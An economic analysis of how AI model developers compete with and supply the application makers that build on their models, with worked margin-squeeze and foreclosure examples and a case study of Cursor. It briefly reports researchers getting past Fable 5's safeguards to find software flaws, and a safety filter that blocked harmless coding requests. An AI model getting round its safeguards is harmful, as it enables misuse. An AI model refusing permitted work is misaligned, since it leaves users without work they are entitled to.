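Developers also risk losing business if they compete with the companies that buy their models, and a few of those companies can account for much of a developer's revenue. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, its five largest customers together brought in about 25%, and none brought in more than 10%. Anthropic expects to keep getting a significant part of its revenue from a limited number of customers.

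Total revenue for those nine months was $33.24 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), so the five largest customers paid about $8.3 billion between them. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by use and have no multi-year commitment (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*), so they could leave quickly. Anthropic, meanwhile, has $637 billion of computing commitments, with minimum payments it owes even if it doesn't use the capacity.

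But the largest customers have less power over Anthropic than they did. In 2025, losing a customer that supplied 12% of revenue would have hurt Anthropic badly, and no customer is that important now. Fried counts about 250 customers paying at least $10 million a year. An application maker that pays $10 million supplies well under a tenth of a percent of Anthropic's revenue, so the risk of angering it is unlikely to keep Anthropic out of a promising market.

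The objection also gets weaker as model access gets cheaper. Suppose a developer sells $100 million of access a year to makers of legal products, at a gross margin of 85%. It could earn $40 million from its own legal product, but would lose half of these sales as customers left in protest. That would cost it $42.5 million of margin, so it would stay out. If competition cut its gross margin to 20% on the same sales, it would lose only $10 million of margin by entering, so it would enter. This supports Narayanan and Kapur's argument, because price competition reduces how much a developer loses by offending customers and also increases its need for new income.

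Customers also need a better alternative. If every leading developer sells a product for lawyers, a company that makes legal software and stops buying models from one competitor has to buy them from another or use an open-weight model.

Anthropic also depends on companies that compete with it. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which Fried describes as investors, computing suppliers and competitors. Anthropic owes the three companies at least $269 billion for computing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). All three sell their own AI products and have kept selling Claude. Companies can compete and trade with each other for years when both earn enough from it. But Anthropic brings these companies far more money than a typical application maker brings Anthropic.

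### When the developer's product costs less than the tokens

A developer that sells both model access and a finished product can set the two prices so close together that rivals that build on its model cannot make a profit. Economists call this a *margin squeeze*. The usual test is whether a rival as efficient as the developer's own product business could cover its costs if it paid the developer's price for model access and matched the developer's price for the product.

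The test is easy to try on Claude's flat subscriptions. The Claude Max plan costs between $100 and $200 a month, according to inter.capital. Employers that pay for Claude Code by the token spend around $270 a month per developer on average. Suppose a rival coding product needs the same $270 of tokens, plus $10 a month for hosting and support.

The rival pays Anthropic's list price, while Anthropic pays only the cost of the computing. Rough estimates from Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 put the computing used to serve customers at about 15% of revenue, and all computing, including research, at about 55%.

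| Per month | Rival, paying list price | Anthropic, serving cost only | Anthropic, all computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use | $270 | $40.50 | $148.50 |
| Other costs | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Total cost | $280 | $50.50 | $158.50 |
| Left at a price of $200 | −$80 | $149.50 | $41.50 |
| Left at a price of $100 | −$180 | $49.50 | −$58.50 |

An equally efficient rival would lose money at either price. Anthropic would cover its serving costs at both prices and would fall short only if the $100 subscription had to pay a full share of the company's research costs. A developer can therefore profit from a subscription priced far below the list price of its tokens.

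The result depends heavily on how much subscribers use. The $270 figure comes from companies that pay by the token, while subscriptions have usage limits and some subscribers hardly use theirs. A rival would sell to both light and heavy users, so the test should use the average subscriber's usage. If that subscriber used $150 of tokens, the rival could match the $200 price and have $40 left. AI Tool Briefing gives a much higher range for large customers, $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month, which would make the squeeze far worse. But that range is second-hand and hard to reconcile with the average in Anthropic's documentation.

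Anthropic's true costs are also uncertain. The 15% and 55% figures are averages over everything it sells, including discounted contracts, so its costs are probably a smaller share of list prices.

Large application makers can offset some of this disadvantage with discounts from model developers. On $270 of use, a discount of about 30% would let the rival break even against the $200 plan, and Replit got a discount of roughly that size from OpenAI. A start-up paying list price could instead switch to a cheaper model. In the earlier bug-fixing example, the same tokens cost half as much with GPT-6.1 Sol as with Claude Opus 5.5. If that were true here too, and the work were as good, the rival would earn $55 a month at a price of $200 but still lose $45 at $100.

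Competition between developers is thus the application makers' best protection against a squeeze, but it is incomplete because OpenAI also includes its coding tool in flat subscriptions.

The squeeze is probably milder outside coding. Claude Enterprise users who don't write code average less than $75 a month, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). When people use few tokens, a flat price can't undercut the cost of those tokens by as much.

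A developer can also squeeze its rivals without trying to. In the example with a single developer, application makers pay $60 for model access. If the developer launches an identical product, it makes the most money by also charging $60, because its own cost is only $20. An application maker that pays $60 for the model can't make a profit at that price. Users benefit at first, as they would if the two companies merged, but they could lose later if the developer, with no independent rivals left, stopped improving the product.

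American and European courts treat a squeeze differently. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that a supplier with no antitrust duty to deal with its rivals doesn't break the law by squeezing them unless its retail price is predatory, which requires a price below cost. On the figures above, a claim against the $200 plan would fail. The European Court of Justice ruled in *TeliaSonera* (2011) that a squeeze by a dominant company can be illegal in its own right. It used a test much like the one with the equally efficient rival.

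Dominance would be hard to show in this market. Brookings cites a Menlo Ventures estimate that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Brookings favors a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, but doubts that Congress will pass one soon. Such a rule would stop a squeeze only if it treated the developer's own product as one of those customers. Otherwise the developer could comply by charging every outsider the same high price.

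### What the share-price falls of February 2026 mean

Shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which both sell information and software to lawyers, fell significantly after Anthropic announced new tools for law and finance. The tools were mostly plugins for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, and automated routine jobs involving a lot of documents.

A share price depends on expected profits over many years, so it can fall a long way before the company loses any customers. Suppose a share is worth $100 if developers stay out of the company's market and $50 if they take half its profits. Investors who see a 10% chance of the bad outcome will pay $95. If a product launch persuades them that the chance is 30%, the price falls more than 10%, to $85.

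Brookings thinks the sell-off was probably an overreaction. It argues that most law and finance firms won't use Anthropic's tools to program their most important software, and will still want an outside supplier to check that it works. This is a good reply to the fear that customers will build their own software, but a less convincing one to the fear that Anthropic will become the outside supplier.

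The falls in share prices are evidence that even established firms are not safe. RELX and Thomson Reuters own large collections of legal material and have served the same customers for decades. If investors were right to worry about them, a start-up with neither advantage is at greater risk. But the launch also reminded investors how good the models themselves had become and how cheaply a new company could build a legal product on them, so they may also have been reacting to that threat.

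### What happened when Amazon and Google entered

Earlier platforms provide a longer record of what happens when a supplier starts competing with the companies that depend on it. Amazon sells goods that compete with those of merchants on its site, and Google makes apps that compete with others on Android. Researchers have compared companies that faced this kind of competition with similar ones that did not.

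Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, tracked more than 160,000 products that only outside merchants were selling on Amazon. Within ten months, Amazon had started selling about 3% of them itself. It tended to choose successful products and avoid those that required a lot of effort from the seller. Shoppers gained because shipping got cheaper, and demand for the products rose. The merchants who had already been selling those products then did less to expand on Amazon.

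Google's entry into photography apps had a more encouraging result. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2018) studied 6,620 Android apps around the launch of Google Photos in 2015. Photography apps became 9.6% more likely to release a major update than similar apps in categories that Google hadn't entered. The researchers attribute this to the attention that Google's launch brought to photography apps. Larger developers with several kinds of app responded most. However, the study measured updates, and an app maker might release more of them while earning less.

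Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses*, found that when Google seemed likely to enter an Android app market, developers put less work into the threatened apps and raised their prices. They shifted their effort to new and unthreatened apps. The threat of entry therefore redirected innovation without ending it, which is some comfort to app makers as a group but not to a developer with only one product.

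The Amazon study is probably the best guide for application makers. A model developer can see which customers' use is growing, much as Amazon can see which products sell. It can then enter the markets that application makers have shown to be worth entering, and legal and coding tools were always likely to be among them. The products Amazon avoided suggest that a small company might be safest in work that takes a lot of effort for each customer and brings in little for a very large competitor.

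The comparison with Amazon and Android is too pessimistic in one respect, because an application maker that changes models keeps its customers, as long as another model developer will sell to it. A merchant who leaves Amazon loses access to most of Amazon's shoppers, and an Android developer can't take its users to another operating system.

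## Refused, restricted and interrupted access to models

An application maker can be denied a model or lose access to it because the developer won't supply a competitor, the developer thinks the model is too dangerous for general sale, a government orders a halt, or there isn't enough computing capacity. All four have happened since mid-2025. The second half of the fifth premise, that developers don't withhold supply, can still hold despite such episodes if the application maker can use another model instead.

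### Anthropic's refusal to supply Windsurf

Windsurf makes a code editor that competes with Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 capacity it had been selling to Windsurf. Anthropic gave less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025).

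Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other inference providers, but not enough at first. It stopped offering Claude models to free users unless they connected their own Anthropic accounts, and it cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Other providers soon had enough capacity for the older Claude models but not for the new Claude 4, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*.

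Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). The main one was the takeover, since he thought it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." The other was limited computing capacity. Brookings suggests that Anthropic also had a competitive motive, because it was just starting to sell Claude Code to the same programmers.

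Later events fit Kaplan's main reason best. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and on 14 July Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, agreed to buy Windsurf. Wu (2025), in *Cognition's acquisition of Windsurf*, told his staff that Windsurf now had full access to the latest Claude models. Paying customers got Claude Sonnet 4 back two days later. Devin also competes with Claude Code, so Anthropic would have had little reason to resume supply if it had mainly wanted to weaken a competing product. A shortage of computing capacity would also be unlikely to end in the same week as the Cognition deal.

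A Windsurf executive told TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) that usage hadn't dropped significantly during the six weeks without Claude, although restoring it was users' top request. Gemini and the other models were apparently good enough to keep customers from leaving. The only evidence for this is Windsurf's own account, and the company had a reason to present itself as healthy because it had just changed hands.

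Anthropic has also cut off competing developers. In August 2025 it blocked OpenAI, which had been comparing Claude with its own models before launching GPT-5. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, whose staff were using Claude through Cursor to help develop their own model. Anthropic's terms also forbid customers to build "a competing product or service" with Claude, which could cover a legal or coding application from an independent maker. The Google and OpenAI terms that Brookings quotes prohibit only competing models, although Brookings treats the three big developers' policies as alike.

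### A model for selected customers

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to put the model on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that this was because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Google, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Other companies couldn't get around the restriction by going through the cloud provider AWS, which limited access to an approved list (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026).

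Only the chosen organizations had ever had the model, so no product stopped working, but the restriction was a risk to their competitors. A small security firm that sells code audits could use only Claude Opus 4.6, while CrowdStrike could use a much stronger model. Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket that the chosen organizations could secure their own products before their rivals could. She also thinks that a group of companies that shares information and excludes outsiders might break American antitrust law. In *Project Glasswing*, Forrester expected many security vendors to depend on Anthropic until another developer had a comparable model.

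The safety reason was probably genuine. Anthropic sells a code-scanning product, Claude Security, but runs it on models that anyone can buy, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). If Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview to beat other security companies, it would probably have used the model in Claude Security. The same announcement, made in June, also added about 150 organizations to the list.

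For most purposes the restriction lasted two months. On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that blocked many security requests. A week earlier it had predicted that many other developers would have such models within 6 to 12 months. By 12 July, Willison (2026) considered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol clearly in the same class. Security companies still face restrictions. Since October they have had to apply for one of three access tiers to use Anthropic's strongest models with fewer requests blocked.

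### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using it. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic supplied to trusted partners. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. All its other models stayed on sale, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

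The government issued the order after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day.

Many products went back to an older Claude model, so their substitute came from the same supplier. GitHub removed Fable 5 from Copilot on the day of the order and kept Claude Opus 4.8 (GitHub, 2026). Cosmic, which makes software for managing website content, automatically moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (Spiro, 2026) explains that the agents stayed on Opus 4.8 after 1 July unless customers switched them back.

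The coding tool Kilo directed its users to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three open-weight models from other developers in *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*. In Kilo's tests, GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting had coded about as well as Fable 5. It was also 40–50% cheaper per token, based on prices in The Next Web. Kilo sells access to hundreds of models, so it benefits when people believe models are easy to replace.

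*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) uses OpenRouter's data to show that Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7% in the week of the launch to 17.6% in the last full week of June. The share of GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese developer Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7%. The article concludes that GLM gained most of the share that Anthropic lost.

That conclusion is too strong. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June (Willison, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, 2026), and a good, cheap new model would have gained users that month anyway. The article's own daily figures show that people were already using about 63 billion tokens a day of an older GLM model in early June, nearly 2% of the total. Using launch week as the baseline also makes Anthropic's loss look large. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic's share was down by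 only 1.5 percentage points, and its volume was up by more than a fifth because total use of OpenRouter had grown by a third.

Substitutes were therefore easy to find, but in three days hardly anyone could have built a product that worked only with Fable 5. Losing a model after a year of adapting prompts and tests to it would be much more disruptive.

In the same weeks, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Most customers had to wait until July. Multihoming (using models from several developers) protects an application maker from one developer's decision, but not from a government that can restrict several leading developers at once. Open-weight models offer more protection, because nobody can remotely switch off a copy that a company has already downloaded.

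### Rationing during a shortage

Developers short of computing capacity usually ration it with *rate limits*, which cap how many tokens or requests a customer can send in a given time. Suppose a coding product has 200 people working at once, each using 100,000 tokens a minute, and its limit is 15 million tokens a minute. The product needs 20 million, so a quarter of the work has to wait or go to another model, even if the product's maker would pay for more.

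Anthropic struggled with capacity for months, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. When it got a large new cluster of chips, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for paying subscribers and substantially raised the API rate limits for its Opus models. The shortage had evidently constrained both its own product and the companies that build on Claude. A developer short of capacity has to choose whom to serve first, and its own subscribers are an obvious choice.

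Anthropic also rationed Fable 5 after its return. Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they would have to pay extra. Anthropic wanted to gauge demand and its computing capacity before committing to more. It then extended the offer to 12 July and again to 19 July. Willison attributes the second extension to the arrival of GPT-5.6 Sol, so competition seems to have eased the rationing.

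Application makers can themselves shift demand between models. When Windsurf was short of Claude capacity, it made Gemini cheaper for its users. This works only if the other developer has spare capacity. If every leading developer is short at once, the product in the example has to send its extra 5 million tokens a minute to a weaker model.

### When refusing a rival pays

Economists call it *foreclosure* when a supplier tries to help its own product by denying rivals an input they need. The supplier can refuse to sell to them at all, or give them slower service or a worse version.

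Suppose a legal application has 1,000 customers, and the developer of its model earns a margin of $30 a month on each customer's tokens. The developer also sells its own legal product, on which it earns $80 per customer. If the developer stops supplying the application, it loses $30,000 a month. Some of the application's customers then leave, and 60% of those who leave buy the developer's product.

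| Best model the application can still get | Customers who leave | Developer's gain on its own product | Developer's lost margin on tokens | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None good enough | 1,000 | $48,000 | $30,000 | +$18,000 |
| A clearly worse one | 500 | $24,000 | $30,000 | −$6,000 |
| An equally good one | 50 | $2,400 | $30,000 | −$27,600 |

A developer profits from refusing access to its model only if more than 625 customers would leave. Competition between developers therefore makes refusals both rarer and less harmful. Brookings makes a similar point about coding, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released much better models within a few months of each other.

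When capacity is short, a developer that refuses a customer can sell the same tokens to somebody else. Refusing then costs it nothing, so even the $2,400 in the last row is a reason to refuse. If Anthropic was as short of capacity in June 2025 as Kaplan suggested, dropping Windsurf may have cost it very little.

Competition also protects application makers less when every supplier sells a competing product. Suppose three developers have equally good models and each sells a product that competes with the same application for legal work. If all three refuse to supply the application, its 1,000 customers leave and each developer gains 200 of them, worth $16,000. Together the developers gain $48,000 and give up only $30,000 in token sales. But any one of them could earn the whole $30,000 by supplying the application, which is more than the $16,000 it would gain if all three refused. Unless they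 have agreed to refuse, which would be legally risky, one of them will probably supply it.

Developers have less reason to break ranks and supply the application as price competition cuts the margin on tokens. At a margin of $10 per customer, a developer would earn $10,000 by supplying the application and $16,000 by joining the refusal. But the last developer willing to sell would have no competitor, so it could raise its price. The application maker would probably still get a model, but would make little profit at that price, much as in a margin squeeze.

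Inference providers that sell no applications don't compete with application makers, so they don't have that reason to refuse them access. Brookings thinks cheap Chinese open-weight models would give application makers an alternative if American developers blocked their access. These models help only if they are good enough for the product.

An application maker can also lose access to rival developers' models when a developer buys it. If OpenAI had bought Windsurf, Windsurf would presumably have lost access to Claude for good, and SpaceX's purchase of Cursor raises the same concern. In the theoretical model of Xu and colleagues, a merger removes the fee between the two companies but commits the product to its owner's model, even if a rival's would be cheaper to adapt. Users gain if experience with the owner's model is valuable enough, but can otherwise lose.

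For now, the second half of the fifth premise holds for most application makers. The substitutes in these episodes were often worse than the models they replaced, but they kept products running. This part of the premise holds least well for products that need a capability only one developer has, as some security tools did in the spring of 2026.

### The proposed rule and the competition authorities

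*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026), a Brookings commentary, proposes a law against unjust discrimination in the price, speed or quality of model access. Developers could still sell applications, but they couldn't cut off a customer for competing with them or use a customer's data to copy its product. The proposal follows older rules that made railroads and telephone companies serve customers on equal terms.

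The rule targets refusals like the one in the Windsurf case, though Anthropic could have defended itself by citing its capacity shortage. With Mythos Preview, a regulator would have had to decide whether the safety reason justified the choice of partners. The rule wouldn't affect a government order. In a shortage, someone would have to define equal treatment, perhaps by cutting everyone's limits by the same percentage, including those of the developer's own product.

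In July 2024, the American, British and EU competition authorities issued a joint statement listing control of key inputs among the risks to competition in AI, though they have different powers to act on that risk.

American law offers application makers little help. Refusing to deal with a competitor isn't necessarily illegal, even for a monopolist, as Brookings explains. The authorities are stricter about companies acting together. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comment on new guidance for collaborations between competitors, according to Singh.

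The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from favoring their own products or discriminating in access. Ramzanali and Wheeler reported in May 2026 that the European Commission had decided not to extend it to generative AI services. Ordinary EU competition law still applies to dominant companies. European courts have usually required proof that an input is indispensable before ruling that a refusal to supply it is illegal, and this is hard to show when several developers sell similar models.

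Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warned in 2024 that companies controlling key inputs for AI might restrict access to protect themselves from competition. Since January 2025 it has had the power to set rules of conduct for companies it designates as having "strategic market status". It gave Google this designation for general search in October 2025 but excluded the Gemini assistant.

### Objections to a duty to supply

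A duty to supply competitors could weaken developers' incentive to invest. Anthropic would gain less from building a better model if it had to sell that model to OpenAI on the terms it offers other customers. The proposed rule wouldn't cap prices, though, so a developer could still profit from selling access and would lose only the extra profit from keeping its best model for its own products.

The effect on discounts may be a bigger problem. If OpenAI had had to offer every similar customer the discount of over 30% it gave Replit, it might not have offered the discount to anyone. Xu and colleagues find a comparable effect for a different rule, which requires developers to publish everything that makes a model easier to adapt. Under that rule, a developer can no longer hope to keep its customer, so it has no reason to charge a low price at the start, and the higher price can outweigh the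 benefit of the extra information.

Any workable rule would also have to let developers refuse dangerous customers, but developers could then use safety as an excuse. Singh recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, and that the large-scale harm it feared didn't follow after the release. She suggests that companies planning a project like Glasswing ask the Justice Department for a formal opinion first. The department could examine whether the security reason is sound, how long the exclusivity should last and what partners may use the model for.

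Quality is the hardest aspect of access to police, because a developer can keep supplying a competitor but give it worse answers. Anthropic did something similar in June 2026, when it deliberately and without warning degraded Fable 5's answers to requests that it suspected of helping to train competing models. It apologized and switched to sending such requests to Opus 4.8 with a visible notice, according to todai (2026), which relays a report from The Verge.

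An application maker would struggle to detect a small drop in a model's quality. If the model's success rate fell from 95% to 93%, the maker would need about 2,200 test questions before the change and another 2,200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, it wouldn't know the cause. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained that Fable 5 had got worse after its return in July. At least part of the explanation was a new safety filter that also caught harmless coding requests. A rule that made developers announce every such substitution would be much easier to enforce than one that required equal quality.

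## Coding tools as a test of the claim: Cursor and its suppliers

The code editor Cursor grew from almost nothing to a $60 billion company in under three years. It ran on models from developers that later began selling competing coding tools, so its history is a test of all five premises.

Cursor is a code editor made by a start-up called Anysphere. At first its AI mainly completed the next few lines of code, but its agents can now take on whole jobs, such as finding a bug, fixing it and testing the result. Anysphere has offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as well as its own, and users can choose which model does a job.

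Coding is probably the hardest market for the claim. It accounts for nearly half of recent tokens on OpenRouter, so model developers have good reason to want the business for themselves. Programmers also want models close to the frontier, so a coding tool can't rely on last year's cheap model as easily as a translation service can. If the claim held for Cursor, it would probably hold in easier markets too, but a failure would be weaker evidence about those markets.

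### Fast growth at a loss

Companies like Cursor usually report *annualized revenue*, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Sulat's *Cursor just hit $2 billion ARR in 26 months* puts Cursor's annualized revenue at about $1 million in December 2023 and $2 billion in February 2026. The other figures below come from Dotan's *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (2025), The Information, and the news site devtake, which relays a TechCrunch report.

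| Date | Annualized revenue | Valuation | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $500 million | $10 billion | Negative by August |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | $29.3 billion | −23% in the quarter to January |
| Spring 2026 | $2.7 billion | Over $50 billion, in talks | Slightly positive |

Sacra estimates $4 billion for May 2026, a good deal more than reporters had found a month or two earlier.

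With a gross margin of −23%, Cursor spent $123 on serving customers for every $100 they paid. Revenue in that quarter was probably around $350 million, so Cursor lost about $80 million before paying for most of its staff. The true gross margin may be worse because, according to The Information, Cursor counts part of its model costs as marketing, which improves the margin without changing the total loss.

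ethanding, in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, cites unnamed sources who say that Cursor had a slightly positive gross margin for at least its first year. This is plausible, because completing a line of code takes few tokens. An agent re-reads files and the conversation at every step, so each customer cost more to serve as the product became more useful.

Dotan attributes most of the loss to a minority of individual programmers whose very heavy use of their subscriptions left Cursor with large bills from Anthropic. Cursor earned much better margins on business customers, who paid partly by the seat and partly by use. If businesses brought in 60% of revenue, as Sacra estimates for 2026, at an assumed gross margin of 10%, an overall margin of −23% means that Cursor spent about $172 on individual users for every $100 they paid.

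Cursor could afford this for a while. In August 2025 it had about 150 employees and around $1 billion in cash, and investors were already offering to invest at twice its June valuation.

### From requests to usage-based prices

In June 2025 Cursor changed its $20 monthly plan. The plan had included 500 requests to the better models, and a long agent job could count as one request, the same as a one-line question. Cursor replaced the 500 requests with $20 of model use at the developers' own prices. Many users ran out much sooner than they expected, and some got surprise charges. On 4 July Cursor apologized for how it had handled the change and offered refunds.

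Cursor's gross margin was still −23% half a year after it introduced usage-based pricing, which should have ended the losses on heavy users. Part of the reason is probably that large customers on annual contracts could keep their old terms until renewal.

Many of those renewals came due in 2026. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) cites The Information's account of an IT consulting firm that had paid about $200,000 a year for 800 licenses. Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million for the same usage and settled for $250,000.

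| | Per year | Per license per month |
|---|---|---|
| Old contract | $200,000 | $21 |
| Cursor's request | $1,500,000 | $156 |
| New contract | $250,000 | $26 |

If this usage cost Cursor close to $1.5 million, Cursor had been losing well over $1 million a year on one customer and would go on losing nearly as much. But Cursor may have requested that amount as an opening bid, since it accepted a sixth of it.

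The drug company Sanofi and the security firm Druva both faced renewals that cost about five times as much as the year before. Sanofi's chief digital officer said he might not renew, because "I get a better deal with Claude Code."

The consulting firm expected to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, about 40 times the value of its new Cursor contract, after paying Anthropic almost nothing in 2025. That amount may cover more than coding, but it suggests that customers were willing to pay large sums for AI and preferred to pay the model's developer.

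Other customers moved to open-source *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model that selects the model's input, runs the tools it calls and returns the results to it. Constantin reports that some companies cut their coding bills by as much as 97% this way. Most of a saving that large must come from using cheaper models. In the earlier bug-fixing example, moving from GPT-5.6 Sol at its June price to DeepSeek's V4 Flash would save almost 99%, if the cheaper model could do the job. ethanding thinks open-weight models still fall short on hard coding tasks, so companies probably can't save this much on all their work.

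The renewal disputes became public at the end of July 2026, just before OpenAI started the price war. By then Cursor had agreed to sell itself.

### Competing with its own suppliers

Anthropic launched Claude Code in early 2025, and OpenAI launched Codex a few months later. Cursor and Claude Code both reached annualized revenue of $1 billion in November 2025. Three months later, Claude Code was at $2.5 billion and Cursor was at $2 billion.

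Because Cursor bought Claude at Anthropic's prices, it faced the margin squeeze described earlier, and its negative gross margin is consistent with one.

In a column on the high valuations of coding start-ups, The Information says that these companies may struggle to differentiate their products, so customers can leave easily. Agents may have made this worse for Cursor. A better editor was a good reason to choose it when people wrote most of the code themselves, but the editor matters less when an agent writes most of it.

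Cursor responded by training its own models. It released its first Composer coding model in October 2025. Sacra credits Composer and cheaper routing of requests with bringing Cursor to a slightly positive gross margin by April 2026.

A modest shift in usage to a cheaper model could have been enough to make Cursor's gross margin positive. If model fees made up all of the $123 that Cursor spent for every $100 of revenue, and it moved 30% of that use to a model that cost a fifth as much, its costs would fall to about $93, for a gross margin of 7%. Individual subscriptions still lost money in the spring, according to devtake.

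Training a model good enough to replace Claude on the hardest jobs takes far more computing power than a company of Cursor's size could easily buy.

### The sale to SpaceX

In April 2026 Cursor and SpaceX announced a partnership to train models, with an option for SpaceX to buy Cursor for $60 billion. The Executive Brief's *SpaceX inks $60B Cursor buy* reports that SpaceX would have owed $10 billion if it didn't complete the purchase. SpaceX had absorbed xAI in February, and xAI's Grok models lagged behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, especially at coding.

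The binding agreement followed on 16 June, days after SpaceX listed its shares. SpaceX paid entirely in shares and based the number on their average price over the seven trading days before completion (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). The sale closed on 14 August.

Cursor gave computing power as its reason, saying SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that were cheaper to run. SpaceX got data that Grok had lacked. *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the two companies had already trained Grok 4.5 together on trillions of tokens of Cursor data.

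### Access to rivals' models after the sale

Two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models in the meantime. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and noted that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. OpenAI was able to cancel because the contract allowed it to do so for a limited period after a change of owner.

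OpenAI let the November deadline pass without cutting off access, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). SpaceX had just renamed the editor Grok Build. The product now offers the whole GPT-6 family, and SpaceX has accepted stricter rules on how it uses the models' output. These rules presumably address the fear that SpaceX would train Grok on that output.

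Still, the dispute apparently kept Cursor from selling access to OpenAI's best model, GPT-6 Astra, for about three months. OpenAI launched the model on 3 September, six days after announcing that Cursor would get no new models. Cursor's users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts instead.

Anthropic and Google didn't announce any such cutoff. SpaceX has merged Cursor with its own coding tool for the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, and AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that this tool now also supports both companies' models. Anthropic had cut off Windsurf a year earlier over a reported sale to OpenAI, but it would be taking a risk if it cut off Cursor, because SpaceX supplies so much of its computing. SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic in May and to Google in June, according to The Next Web's *Elon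 Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. One customer, probably Anthropic, accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter.

### The five premises applied to Cursor

The first premise, that several developers improve fast and none stays ahead for long, clearly held. Cursor could offer each new model almost as soon as it came out, including GPT-5 on launch day. Better models turned Cursor from a tool that completes lines of code into one that does whole coding tasks, which brought in customers. But the same progress also made Claude Code and Codex possible.

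The price of a given level of coding ability fell, so the second premise also held. But Cursor's costs rose faster than its revenue through January 2026, because its customers kept moving to better models and longer jobs. The largest price cuts came too late to help Cursor while it was still independent.

The third premise held only in a technical sense. Few products can change models more easily than Cursor, whose users pick one from a menu. But that menu also weakened Cursor's position in negotiations. If Cursor had dropped Claude to get a discount from OpenAI, programmers who preferred Claude could have switched to Claude Code. Replit negotiated its discount from a stronger position, probably because people who describe an app in plain words care less about which model builds it.

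**On the fourth premise, there is little sign that Cursor kept any of the gain as profit.** It sold below cost in 2025 and barely covered its direct costs in spring 2026. Most of the gain went to programmers, and Cursor's investors paid for part of it.

The first half of the fifth premise failed because Cursor's two most important suppliers entered its market. The second half held while Cursor was independent, since no major developer is known to have cut it off until a competitor owned it. That dispute ended in a deal.

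### Two readings of the sale

The sale can support the claim that rivalry benefits application makers. Competing developers gave Cursor several excellent models to build on, and its owners sold it for $60 billion. Rivalry also helped create a buyer, because SpaceX needed to catch up in coding and Cursor had the data and customers to help. A developer already far ahead would have had less reason to pay so much. Cursor's owners therefore gained mostly because a developer that had fallen behind wanted their company. The claim's supporters usually expect the gains to come from cheap models instead.

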